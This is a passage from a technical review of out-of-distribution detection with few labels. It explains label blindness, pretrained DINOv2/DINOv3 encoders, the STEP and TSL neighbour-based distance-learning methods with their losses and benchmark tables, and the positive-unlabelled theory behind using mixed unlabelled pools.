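Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, describe a case in which label-free detection must fail. Suppose an input has two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the network can solve its training task from $x_1$ alone. If the network keeps only the information the task requires, its features contain nothing about $x_2$. No score computed from those features can detect a new class that differs from the known ones only in $x_2$. Yang and colleagues call this failure label blindness.

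For example, SimCLR can match two copies of a photograph by recognising the person, so its training does little to make it learn whether the person looks angry or afraid. Real networks usually keep more information than the minimum needed for matching, so the theorem's strict conditions rarely hold, but a network could still keep too little about expressions to be useful.

In their test, Yang and colleagues randomly chose a quarter of a dataset's classes as outliers and trained on the rest. They call these outliers adjacent because the same face can appear in both the outlier and training classes with different expressions. The table gives AUROC.

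| Method | Facial expressions | Car models | Dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis score as in SSD | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbours | 52.0 | 52.5 | 61.1 |
| Classifier with labels, softmax score | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |

The result for cars is especially relevant to the low-label setting because the dataset has only about 42 training photographs per class. The labelled classifier still beat SimCLR by more than 16 points. However, SimCLR was at a disadvantage because it had only those roughly 6,000 photographs to learn from, and a large unlabelled pool might have narrowed the gap. Even the labelled classifier was far from usable, with an FPR95 of 89%.

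This failure was much less severe on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where SimCLR detected held-out classes fairly well. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because the classes in those datasets look more different from one another. They also propose adding a very small number of labels to make the features sensitive to the relevant differences, but leave open how many would be needed.

### Encoders trained on far more images

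Researchers can also use an existing encoder as it is. Meta's DINOv2, for example, learned its features from a very large collection of unlabelled images. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) computed nearest-neighbour distances between DINOv2 features, with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the ID data. The average FPR95 on four common outlier datasets was 29.3%, compared with 54.2% for the best of the CLIP-type models they tested.

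Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned DINOv2 on the ImageNet training data, and detection got worse on three of the four outlier datasets. Fine-tuning can therefore make good features worse at detecting outliers, even when ID data are abundant. A plausible reason is that it keeps the information that distinguishes the known classes from each other and discards other information, including some that would help detect outliers.

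Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested three sizes of the successor model from *DINOv3* (2025). They left the encoder unchanged and compared two detectors fitted to unlabelled ID images. One was a single Gaussian with a Mahalanobis score, much like SSD. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features and checks whether the learned distribution has its usual shape around a new input. The table gives AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and the average for 200 ImageNet classes against two sets of near outliers.

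| DINOv3 encoder | CIFAR-10: Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10: ReSCOPED | ImageNet-200: Mahalanobis | ImageNet-200: ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 86.4 | 86.4 | 70.7 | 61.4 |
| Base | 92.3 | 91.9 | 79.7 | 83.4 |
| Large | 97.0 | 96.9 | 88.7 | 88.2 |

Moving from the small encoder to the large one affected results far more than the choice of detector. On the reverse CIFAR pair, where SSD had reached 69.6%, ReSCOPED with the large encoder reached 94.3%, close to earlier results from large networks fine-tuned with all the labels. The small encoder did worse on CIFAR-10 than SSD, whose encoder was trained on CIFAR-10 itself, so pretraining on more images does not guarantee better features for a particular task.

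The data used to pretrain these encoders probably included many of the "unknown" classes, since large image collections contain most everyday objects. Rare skin diseases and unfamiliar tumours are less likely to appear in that data, so the gains on photographs may not carry over to medical images.

Both detectors still need a clean set of ID images, and Barkley and colleagues do not vary its size. If the pool is mixed, nearest-neighbour search over the few labelled images would be safer. Sun and colleagues needed only about ten reference images per class once they had good features, so 25 labels per class might be enough with DINOv2 or DINOv3.

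Pretrained encoders can also miss some kinds of outliers. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that DINOv2 was the best of its encoders at detecting new classes but could barely detect corruptions such as blur and noise. One would expect this of an encoder that learned to give altered copies of an image the same features. The study also proposes a way to choose an encoder before seeing any outliers, which uses ID class labels to measure how strongly a detector's scores differ between the known classes. A stronger difference went with better detection of CIFAR-100 images (rank correlation 0.77), but the comparison covered only six models.

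In industrial inspection, a handful of reference images can be enough to detect defects. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes the standard method. DINOv2 divides each normal reference image into small patches and computes features for every patch, which the detector stores. The detector then scores each patch of a new image by its distance to the most similar stored patch. A 448-by-448-pixel image has 1,024 patches, so five images provide more than 5,000 reference points. This method suits scratches and cracks, which make individual patches look wrong. It is less promising for detecting unknown classes, because a fox may consist almost entirely of patches that could belong to a dog.

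## Distances in a space learned from neighbours: STEP and TSL

Zhou and colleagues designed their detector, STEP, for labelled sets too small to give a reliable covariance matrix. STEP still computes Mahalanobis distances, but mainly to find each image's nearest neighbours among all the training images. It then learns a new space in which neighbours stay close while other images move apart, and scores an input by its distance to the nearest class centre in that space. A year later, He and colleagues introduced TSL (topological structure learning), which keeps this approach but changes which pairs of images are pulled together and which are pushed apart in training.

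### From features to a score

STEP starts with a SimCLR encoder trained on the labelled set and the mixed pool together. According to the supplement to *STEP*, it joins the outputs of the network's first layer and its three main blocks into one long feature vector. Let $\phi_i$ be this vector for image $i$. STEP estimates the covariance $\hat\Sigma$ from the labelled images alone, which gives the Mahalanobis distance between any two images:

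$$\text{MD}(i,j)=\sqrt{(\phi_i-\phi_j)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\phi_i-\phi_j)}.$$

With CIFAR-10 as the known classes there are about 59,000 training images, which form 1.7 billion pairs. Using this formula for every pair would be slow, because the number of multiplications grows with the square of the number of features. STEP therefore uses a Cholesky decomposition, which finds a matrix $P_{\text{MD}}$ such that

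$$P_{\text{MD}}^\top P_{\text{MD}}=\hat\Sigma^{-1},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \text{MD}(i,j)=\lVert P_{\text{MD}}\phi_i-P_{\text{MD}}\phi_j\rVert.$$

Multiplying each image's features by $P_{\text{MD}}$ once makes Euclidean distances equal to the Mahalanobis distances, so standard software can search for neighbours quickly. For two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.25, $P_{\text{MD}}$ halves the first feature and doubles the second.

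The decomposition assumes that $\hat\Sigma$ is invertible. With 250 labels, the features joined from four layers almost certainly have too many dimensions for that, so in practice the calculation needs a pseudo-inverse or some form of shrinkage.

STEP next links every image to its $K=12$ nearest neighbours by Mahalanobis distance. Let $B(i)$ be the neighbours of image $i$. The aim is to find a matrix $P$ that spreads the images out as far as possible without changing the distances between neighbours:

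$$\max_P\sum_{i,j}\lVert P\phi_i-P\phi_j\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert P\phi_i-P\phi_n\rVert=\text{MD}(i,n)\ \text{ for } n\in B(i).$$

Taken literally, this objective would generally reproduce the Mahalanobis distance that STEP was meant to replace. The constraints depend on $P$ only through $P^\top P$, which has $d(d+1)/2$ distinct entries for $d$ features, or 131,328 for 512 features. The 59,000 images give at least 354,000 different pairs of neighbours, each of which adds one equation. Unless there are directions in which neighbours never differ, the only solution is the Mahalanobis one, $P^\top P=\hat\Sigma^{-1}$.

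STEP works because its training relaxes the constraints. At each step it draws two random images $i$ and $j$ and a random neighbour $n$ of image $i$, and it minimises the sum of two losses:

$$L_{\text{keep}}=\max\big(0,\ \lVert P\phi_i-P\phi_n\rVert-\text{MD}(i,n)\big),\qquad L_{\text{unzip}}=-\lVert P\phi_i-P\phi_j\rVert.$$

The first loss penalises neighbours for moving farther apart but not for moving closer together. The second rewards distance between random pairs. The detector then uses the distance to the nearest class centre $\hat\mu_c$, which STEP computes from the labelled images:

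$$S_{\text{STEP}}(x)=-\min_c\lVert P\phi(x)-P\hat\mu_c\rVert.$$

The relaxed version resembles Maximum Variance Unfolding, an older method for representing high-dimensional data in fewer dimensions. *Perturbation Bounds for Procrustes, Classical Scaling, and Trilateration* (2018) describes that method as maximising the squared distances between all pairs of points while keeping neighbours from moving farther apart. Maximum Variance Unfolding can move each point separately, whereas STEP has to move all images with one matrix. STEP can also score new images, because its matrix applies to any feature vector.

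*On the convergence of maximum variance unfolding* (2012) proves that the older method's solution approaches that of a continuous version of the problem as the sample grows. The proof does not cover STEP's relaxed losses, and Zhou and colleagues name the lack of solid theory as a limitation of their work.

### Two clusters, with and without links between them

A small example shows how the losses can separate outliers. Suppose four dogs and four foxes have two features each, scaled so that Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances agree. The dogs are at (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3), and the foxes are at (2.5, 0), (2.5, 1), (2.5, 2) and (2.5, 3). Each animal is linked to those directly above and below it. Only the dog at (0, 0) has a label, so it serves as the class centre.

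Stretching the first feature by a factor of four moves the foxes to 10 and changes no distance between linked neighbours.

| Animals | Distance to the centre before | Distance to the centre after |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Foxes | 2.50, 2.69, 3.20, 3.91 | 10.00, 10.05, 10.20, 10.44 |

Before the stretch, two foxes are closer to the centre than the farthest dog, and AUROC is 87.5%. After it, AUROC is 100%. The stretch lowers $L_{\text{unzip}}$ without raising $L_{\text{keep}}$, so training will produce it.

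Real clusters are rarely this separate, and some images will have neighbours in the other group. Let $\pi$ be the share of outliers among the training images and $q$ the share of neighbour links that join an outlier to an ID image. When the gap is already wide, stretching it further raises $L_{\text{keep}}$ in proportion to $q$ and lowers $L_{\text{unzip}}$ in proportion to $2\pi(1-\pi)$, the share of random pairs that cross the gap. The stretch therefore pays as long as

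$$q<2\pi(1-\pi).$$

STEP can tolerate many wrong links between neighbours. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, about 15% of the training images are outliers, so up to 26% of the neighbour links could join an inlier to an outlier before stretching the space stopped helping to separate the two groups.

But nothing in the losses marks foxes as unknown. If the pool also held poodles at −2.5 on the first feature, the same stretch would move them to −10. Without a labelled poodle to pull the class centre towards them, the detector would reject them along with the foxes. This error is more likely with four labels per class than with 25, because fewer labels cover less of the variety within a class.

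### Why neighbours can survive a bad covariance

Zhou and colleagues trust the estimated Mahalanobis distance between close neighbours but not between distant images. They argue that when the covariance is inaccurate, the relationship between non-neighbouring images is uncertain and has to be established through chains of links between neighbours.

The example with dogs and foxes gives this argument some support. Suppose an error in the covariance makes the detector give too little weight to squared differences along the first feature, which separates the two species. If the weight is more than 20% too low, the fox at (2.5, 2) appears closer to the class centre than the dog at (0, 3). For a fox to become a dog's nearest neighbour, the weight would have to be more than 84% too low, because the nearest dog is at a distance of 1 and the nearest fox at 2.5. Comparisons with the class centre are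 much more sensitive to such errors because an unusual ID image can be about as far from the centre as an outlier.

The advantage depends on how compact the groups are. If an image's twelfth neighbour is almost as far away as the nearest image of another kind, a small error can change which images are linked. Hundreds of noisy features make this a real risk because they tend to make all distances similar. A large pool helps because having more images brings each image's neighbours closer.

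Restricting the comparison to neighbours also does not help when the covariance estimate has completely removed a direction. A dog and a fox that differ only in that direction would be each other's nearest neighbours, so STEP would try to keep them together.

### A loss with no lowest value

The published losses have a mathematical flaw, which appears when one multiplies $P$ by a growing constant $c$. Let $A$ be the average distance between neighbours after projection with $P$, and $B$ the average distance between random pairs. Multiplying $P$ by $c$ multiplies both averages by $c$. The penalty in $L_{\text{keep}}$ can never exceed the projected distance itself, so

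$$L(cP)\le cA-cB=-c\,(B-A).$$

Random pairs lie farther apart than neighbours, so $B-A$ is positive and the loss falls without limit as $c$ grows. Before the stretch, the linked animals in the example are 1 apart, and the average distance over all pairs is 2.38. The loss is −2.4 at $c=1$, −14.8 at $c=10$ and −139.5 at $c=100$.

A change of scale alone does not harm detection, because it multiplies every distance to a class centre by the same factor and leaves the ranking and AUROC unchanged. The threshold does change with the scale, so an engineer would have to reset it after any further training.

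The flaw also affects the shape of the projection. Once neighbours are farther apart than their Mahalanobis distance, the gradient of $L_{\text{keep}}$ no longer depends on that distance. It only pulls neighbours together, while $L_{\text{unzip}}$ pushes random pairs apart. If $P$ grows large enough for this to happen to nearly all neighbours, training stops preserving the original distances and favours directions in which random pairs differ much more than neighbours do. How strongly it favours them depends on the starting point, the learning rate and when training stops.

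Zhou and colleagues stopped training after 1,500 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.0003. They also used weight decay, which shrinks $P$ slightly at every step and would in principle stop its growth, but their setting of 0.0001 is far too weak to matter. Even if each epoch was a full pass through the images, training took about 173,000 steps. Over that many steps, weight decay with plain gradient descent shrinks $P$ by only about 0.5%.

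Zhou and colleagues tracked the loss and AUROC throughout training, and on their benchmarks AUROC generally kept rising as the loss fell. The exact stopping point therefore mattered little in these tests. This is little evidence about longer training or other data, and someone with no known outliers could not measure AUROC to check.

The code may also differ from the published formula. He and colleagues write that they follow STEP in setting the number of neighbours to 12 and a margin to 3, but the loss in the STEP paper has no margin. If the code included one, it would have limited the growth.

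### What STEP achieved

On the patches cut from Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, STEP reached an AUROC of 99.99% with either CIFAR dataset as the known classes. The shrunken pictures were harder, and the table compares STEP with UOOD on these. UOOD, Yu and Aizawa's 2019 method, trains two classifiers to disagree on outliers and uses their disagreement as the score. Unlike STEP, the tuned version of UOOD used known outliers to choose the final model.

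| Known classes | Outliers, shrunken | STEP: AUROC | STEP: FPR95 | UOOD: AUROC | UOOD, tuned: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 95.61 | 17.6 | 84.7 | 92.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 99.07 | 4.5 | 80.9 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 93.51 | 23.2 | 84.8 | 95.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 98.20 | 8.3 | 97.6 | 99.0 |

STEP was also more consistent across repeated runs. On CIFAR-10 against LSUN, its standard deviation was 0.2 points, compared with 24 for untuned UOOD. With 400 labels for 100 classes, however, tuned UOOD did slightly better than STEP on both sets of downscaled images.

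These figures are high for so few labels, but the encoder and the projection were both trained on the unlabelled test outliers. The shrunken pictures may also contain the resizing artefacts that Tack and colleagues found. The results therefore show that STEP can pick out a group of outliers already in its pool, which is easier than recognising a new kind.

Zhou and colleagues added the parts of STEP one at a time on CIFAR-10 to find out which ones matter. In the second row of the table, they replace the direct distance to a class centre with the shortest route through neighbour links, without learning a projection.

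| Version | Tiny ImageNet, shrunken | LSUN, shrunken |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 90.96 | 93.46 |
| Shortest route through neighbours | 91.26 | 97.35 |
| Projection trained with $L_{\text{unzip}}$ only | 79.58 | 80.38 |
| Full STEP | 95.62 | 99.07 |

The evidence for trusting only close neighbours is strong on LSUN but almost absent on Tiny ImageNet. On LSUN, following neighbour links accounts for about 70% of STEP's total gain, even with the same poor covariance. On Tiny ImageNet, it adds 0.3 points, well within the variation between runs, so almost all the gain there comes from the projection.

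Removing $L_{\text{keep}}$ lowers AUROC to 11 to 13 points below that of the plain Mahalanobis distance. Without this loss, training stretches whichever directions vary most over the whole pool, whether or not they separate groups of images. Sehwag and colleagues had found such directions to be the least useful for detection.

Zhou and colleagues also varied the number of labels. They report that STEP tolerates large changes in it and still performs acceptably when labels are extremely scarce. This is plausible, because STEP uses labels only to estimate the covariance and the class centres. The centres are fairly robust, with an expected squared error of 4% of the variance within the class when estimated from 25 labels and 25% when estimated from four. The covariance estimate gets much worse with fewer labels, so a stable AUROC would mean that STEP does not depend heavily on it, as the neighbour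 argument predicts.

STEP's results also changed little when the number of neighbours varied between 2 and 18. They were slightly better with fewer neighbours, possibly because a shorter list contains fewer links between outliers and ID images.

Zhou and colleagues also fixed the pool at 10,000 images and varied the share of outliers from 10% to 90%. AUROC was fairly stable but fell on the harder datasets when the share was very low or very high. This is consistent with the condition for stretching the gap, which allows up to 50% of the links to cross the gap when half the images are outliers, but only 18% when 10% or 90% are. The smaller pool also lowered AUROC, so STEP needs many unlabelled images even though it needs few labels.

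They then trained STEP with scaled-down Tiny ImageNet pictures in the pool and tested it on other outliers. The table compares its AUROC with that of SSD, Sehwag and colleagues' label-free detector, with both using the same encoder.

| Test outliers | STEP | SSD |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, shrunken (in the pool) | 95.6 | 68.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, patches | 93.2 | 83.9 |
| LSUN, shrunken | 98.3 | 67.9 |
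| LSUN, patches | 91.7 | 94.6 |
| iSUN, another set of scenes | 97.4 | 70.0 |

SSD did worst on shrunken Tiny ImageNet, shrunken LSUN and iSUN, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the outliers in its training data. STEP avoided this problem because its class centres come only from labelled images. But STEP did better on shrunken LSUN pictures, which show different scenes from the training outliers, than on patches of classes that were in its pool. This suggests that the projection had partly learned to recognise how the training outliers were processed.

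### What TSL changes

He and colleagues criticise STEP for treating all 12 neighbours as equally reliable, pushing apart any random pair, and making little use of the labels. TSL uses the same kind of encoder, the same covariance estimate and a neighbour graph with $K=12$, but it sorts pairs of images into four kinds and applies a different loss to each.

Its first change is to distinguish mutual neighbours from one-way neighbours. Two images are mutual neighbours if each is among the other's 12 nearest. For example, if three points lie on a line at 0, 1 and 5 and each has only one neighbour, the points at 0 and 1 are mutual neighbours. The point at 5 has the point at 1 as its neighbour, but the link is one-way because the point at 1 is closer to 0. Similarly, an outlier at the edge of a known class can have only ID images as neighbours without being a neighbour of any of them. One-way links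 are therefore weaker evidence that two images belong together.

TSL limits the distance between neighbours with

$$L_{\text{pair}}=\max\big(0,\ \lVert P\phi_i-P\phi_n\rVert-\lambda\,\text{MD}(i,n)\big),$$

where $\lambda=0.5$ for mutual neighbours and $\lambda=6$ for one-way neighbours. STEP's equivalent is $\lambda=1$ for both. TSL thus tries to halve the distance between mutual neighbours but lets one-way neighbours move six times as far apart as before.

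TSL also uses labels to train the projection. It applies the same loss to every pair of labelled images from one class, with $\lambda=0.1$, so that each class contracts to a tenth of its original size. The 250 labels on CIFAR-10 provide 3,000 such pairs, but the 400 on CIFAR-100 provide only 600, because each class has four labelled images, which form six pairs.

TSL is also more selective about which images to push apart. In STEP's CIFAR-10 experiments, about 7% of random pairs are ID images of the same class, and $L_{\text{unzip}}$ pushes them apart anyway. TSL ranks all images by their distance from image $i$ and treats only those beyond rank $\beta K$ as negatives. With $\beta=4{,}000$ and $K=12$ that is rank 48,000, which leaves the farthest 11,000 or so of the 59,000 images. For these negative pairs the loss is

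$$L_{\text{far}}=\max\big(0,\ M-\lVert P\phi_i-P\phi_j\rVert\big),\qquad M=3.$$

This margin removes the flaw in STEP's loss, which can keep falling as distances grow. Once a negative pair is at least 3 apart, moving it farther apart doesn't lower TSL's loss. All of TSL's losses are zero or positive, so their total can't fall below zero. Multiplying $P$ by an ever larger constant eventually raises the total, because neighbours exceed their limits while the loss from negative pairs stops falling. The result can still depend on when training stops.

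The margin also determines which limits matter, because the push stops at 3 and a limit well above that will rarely have any effect. The limit is below 3 only if the pair's original Mahalanobis distance was under 0.5 for one-way neighbours, 6 for mutual neighbours, or 30 for labelled pairs. With 128 features and a correct covariance, two images of the same class would typically be about 16 apart. The limit on one-way neighbours therefore probably has almost no effect, and the labelled pairs may account for much of the pull.

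### How much better TSL is

He and colleagues ran both methods themselves, four times each. Both had an AUROC of at least 99.99% on the patches, so their results differ noticeably only on the shrunken pictures.

| Known classes | Outliers, shrunken | STEP: AUROC | TSL: AUROC | STEP: FPR95 | TSL: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 95.2 | 98.5 | 20.7 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 99.3 | 99.9 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
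| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 96.6 | 98.9 | 13.5 | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 97.9 | 99.6 | 9.8 | 1.8 |

The reduction in FPR95 is large and consistent, but the AUROC gains are small enough for details of the set-up to matter. On CIFAR-100 against Tiny ImageNet, this run of STEP scored three points higher than in Zhou and colleagues' paper, which is more than the 2.3-point gap between STEP and TSL.

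To see where the improvement comes from, He and colleagues added TSL's changes to STEP one after another. The table gives FPR95 on the shrunken Tiny ImageNet pictures.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| STEP | 20.4 | 12.2 |
| + mutual and one-way neighbours | 13.4 | 8.0 |
| + selected negative pairs | 7.4 | 6.1 |
| + labelled pairs (full TSL) | 2.8 | 3.7 |

Every addition helped, including on LSUN. Selecting the negative pairs helped more on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, as expected, because a random pair is ten times as likely to come from the same class with ten classes as with 100. But He and colleagues used one fixed random seed for this test. Full TSL had an FPR95 of 2.8% on CIFAR-10 here, compared with an average of 5.3% over four runs, so the contribution of each step is uncertain by a few percentage points.

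The tests of individual settings give less support for the new kinds of pairs. On CIFAR-100 against Tiny ImageNet, raising $\lambda$ for mutual neighbours from 0.5 to 6, the limit used for one-way neighbours, changed AUROC from 98.93% to 98.92%. Treating the two kinds differently therefore made no measurable difference in that test. The improvement in the ablation may have come from changing STEP's limit of $\lambda=1$ instead.

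The choice of $\beta$ raises a similar doubt. AUROC was 98.06% when every image could be a negative and 98.93% with $\beta=1$, which excludes only the 12 nearest neighbours. That exclusion affects about one random pair in 5,000, so it seems unlikely to cause the whole gain. AUROC hardly changed between $\beta=1$ and $\beta=4{,}500$, then fell at higher values, probably because too few negatives remained. He and colleagues ran this test only on CIFAR-100, where same-class pairs are already rare, so careful selection could still matter on CIFAR-10.

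TSL still did better than STEP when the test outliers were not in the pool. With 80% of the shrunken Tiny ImageNet images in the pool and the other 20% held out for testing, TSL's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 5.1%, almost the same as before, while STEP's was 29.3%. Both methods did much worse when the pool and the test set contained differently processed versions of Tiny ImageNet.

| Known classes | Outliers in the pool | Test outliers | STEP: AUROC | TSL: AUROC | STEP: FPR95 | TSL: FPR95 |
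|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patches | Shrunken | 80.8 | 87.3 | 58.7 | 42.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shrunken | Patches | 91.1 | 93.8 | 57.3 | 34.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Patches | Shrunken | 74.6 | 82.3 | 72.3 | 57.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Shrunken | Patches | 91.1 | 94.6 | 48.7 | 29.5 |

Going from patches to shrunken pictures was harder for both methods than the reverse, which was the only direction tested in the STEP paper's example. With patches in the pool, STEP's AUROC on CIFAR-100 was less than a point above the 73.9% that the Mahalanobis score reached in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

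He and colleagues also ran a test that avoids differences in image processing by taking both the known classes and the outliers from CIFAR-10. They treated the six animal classes as known and the four vehicle classes as outliers. They labelled 25 images per animal class and put the remaining training images of all ten classes into the pool, so that vehicles made up 40% of it. On new images, STEP had an AUROC of 90.7% and an FPR95 of 41.9%, while TSL had an AUROC of 93.9% and an FPR95 of 24.9%.

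This is probably the best estimate of what the two methods can do with few labels, because the known and unknown images come from the same source. Both methods did clearly worse here than on LSUN or the Tiny ImageNet patches, even though animals should be easy to tell from vehicles and the pool contained thousands of examples of every vehicle class. Differences between datasets that have nothing to do with the classes probably explain part of the near-perfect scores on LSUN and the Tiny ImageNet patches.

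### After STEP and TSL

Later work has looked for outliers in mixed pools without learning a distance. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proposed SAL, which trains a classifier on the labelled images and computes a gradient for each pool image, which describes how that image would change the classifier's parameters. SAL treats images with unusual gradients as candidate outliers and trains a second classifier to separate them from the labelled images. *Medix* (2025) also uses gradients to find outliers in a mixed pool.

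Du, Fang and colleagues reran SAL in TSL's experimental setting. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and shrunken LSUN pictures in both the pool and the test set, FPR95 was 0.6% for SAL, 1.8% for TSL and 9.8% for STEP. The gap was wider when the pool held patches of Tiny ImageNet and the test set held shrunken pictures, with FPR95 at 43.1% for SAL, 57.5% for TSL and 72.3% for STEP. With the shrunken pictures in the pool and the patches in the test set, the figures were 19.3%, 29.5% and 48.7%.

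SAL's lead is notable because its first step relies on a classifier trained with labels, and ODIN had failed in the same setting because of that component. A classifier too weak to give useful confidence scores may still sort a pool well enough for a second model to learn from the result. But even SAL accepted more than 40% of the shrunken pictures after training on patches of the same classes, so replacing the learned distance did not remove the dependence on which outliers the pool contains.

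## Separating known from unknown classes in a mixed unlabelled pool

In theory, SAL does not need to pick out likely outliers before training its detector. With unlimited data, a classifier trained to tell labelled images from pool images would rank inputs as well as any detector can, even if most of the pool is in-distribution (ID). This no longer holds with 250 labels, and methods for mixed pools differ mainly in how they handle that problem.

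### The pool as a stand-in for outliers

Suppose a share $\pi$ of the pool consists of outliers. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the density of ID inputs at $x$, which describes how common inputs like $x$ are among ID data, and let $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the same for outliers. The density of the pool is then

$$p_{\text{pool}}(x)=(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)+\pi\,p_{\text{out}}(x),$$

and dividing by the ID density gives

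$$\frac{p_{\text{pool}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}=(1-\pi)+\pi\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}.$$

The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that, for any given share of ID inputs accepted, no score lets in fewer outliers than $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$. Estimating this ratio directly requires known outliers. But the ratio on the left increases with $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$ as long as $\pi$ is above zero, so both rank inputs in the same order, and the left-hand ratio can be estimated from just ID examples and the pool.

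An ordinary classifier can learn it. If labelled and pool images count equally in training, the ideal estimate of the probability that $x$ came from the labelled set is

$$g(x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+p_{\text{pool}}(x)}=\frac{1}{1+p_{\text{pool}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)},$$

which is highest for the inputs that look most ID. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, proposed this reduction to two-way classification, and Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, developed it further. It needs examples known to be ID but makes no use of their classes, so a person only has to confirm that an image shows one of the known conditions, not which one.

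The pool adds information that ID data alone cannot supply. A detector based only on $p_{\text{in}}$ has to reject whatever is rare among ID inputs. Blanchard and colleagues show that this is the best rule only if outliers are spread evenly over the region where ID inputs occur. Such a detector would miss foxes that look like common dogs. If fox-like images appear three times as often in the pool as expected from the labelled set, the excess reveals that foxes are present, but a single fox would not produce a noticeable excess.

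The argument also assumes that the labelled images and the ID part of the pool come from the same distribution. Most of Roy and colleagues' unlabelled skin photographs came from different countries than the labelled ones. A classifier could separate those two sets by camera or lighting and learn nothing about unknown diseases.

### Estimating the share of outliers

The ranking does not depend on $\pi$, but an engineer may want to know $\pi$ in order to estimate how many accepted inputs are outliers. Any detector provides a lower limit. If it accepts a share $A_{\text{in}}$ of ID inputs and a share $A_{\text{pool}}$ of the pool, then $A_{\text{pool}}\ge(1-\pi)A_{\text{in}}$, and so

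$$\pi\ge 1-\frac{A_{\text{pool}}}{A_{\text{in}}}.$$

A detector that accepts 60% of ID inputs and 51% of the pool therefore implies that at least 15% of the pool are outliers.

The exact share of outliers is harder to find. A pool that seems to have one outlier in six could equally be half outliers, if two thirds of those outliers had exactly the same distribution as ID inputs. Even unlimited data could not distinguish the two cases. Blanchard and colleagues therefore define $\pi$ as the smallest share of outliers that explains the difference between the pool and the ID data. This equals the true share if the outliers do not contain a component distributed like the ID data. In practice, it is enough for some kinds of ID input to have almost no lookalikes among the outliers. For those inputs, $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$ is close to zero, and the ratio of pool density to ID density falls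 to about $1-\pi$.

With few labels, even the lower limit on $\pi$ is weak. If the 60% in the example came from 50 held-out ID images, its 95% margin of error would be about 14 points. The true figure could then be as low as 46%, which is below the 51% accepted from the pool, so the data would be compatible with no outliers. Blanchard and colleagues also prove that no useful upper limit on $\pi$ holds for every distribution, so a sample cannot show that a pool contains no outliers.

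If the pool contains no examples of unknown classes, the labelled and unlabelled data have the same distribution, and the classifier's ranking is random. Blanchard and colleagues suggest adding a few artificial points, spread evenly over the range of the data, so that the detector rejects rare inputs instead. This is unlikely to help with raw images, since a network can recognise random pixels without learning anything about the known classes.

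### What goes wrong with 250 labels

In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zhou and colleagues, the pool holds 49,750 ID images and about 10,000 outliers. A classifier trained to separate labelled images from the pool treats the whole pool as negative, although about 83% of it is ID. This does no harm in the ideal case, but it limits what a correct classifier can output. For an image of a kind that never occurs among the outliers, $g(x)$ is only 55%, so even an ordinary dog scores close to 50%. The 50% value itself occurs where outliers and ID images are equally dense, and $g(x)$ falls to 29% where outliers are ten times as dense.

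A flexible network can reduce its training loss much further by memorising the 250 labelled images. It then gives those images a probability of almost 100% and everything else almost zero. The pool contains about 4,975 dogs and the labelled set contains 25, so a new dog will usually resemble an unlabelled one most closely, and the network will reject it.

The theory gives the same warning. Blanchard and colleagues compare a classifier fitted to finite samples with the best one available. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the extra share of outliers that the fitted classifier accepts is at most

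$$\frac{c}{\pi}\,(\varepsilon_n+\varepsilon_m),\qquad \varepsilon_k=\sqrt{\frac{V\log k-\log\delta}{k}},$$

where $n$ is the number of known ID examples, $m$ is the size of the pool and $c$ is an unspecified constant. $V$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that this type of classifier can divide into two groups in every possible way. With 250 labels and 59,750 pool images, and leaving out the small term in $\delta$, $\varepsilon_n$ is 11 times as large as $\varepsilon_m$, so enlarging the pool hardly improves the guarantee. If the network can memorise any division of 250 images, $V$ is at least 250 and $\varepsilon_n$ is at least 2.3. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee is empty unless $c$ happens to be very small.

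The factor $1/\pi$ appears because outliers are only part of the pool. If two classifiers accept the same share of ID images but one accepts 1 percentage point more of this pool, it accepts 6 percentage points more of the outliers.

Learning from known members of one class and an unlabelled mixture is called positive-unlabelled learning, and much of that field tries to correct for the positives hidden in the pool. Let $\ell(x)$ be the penalty for treating $x$ as ID when it is an outlier. The mixture formula gives the average penalty on outliers without any known outliers:

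$$\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{pool}}[\ell]-(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[\ell].$$

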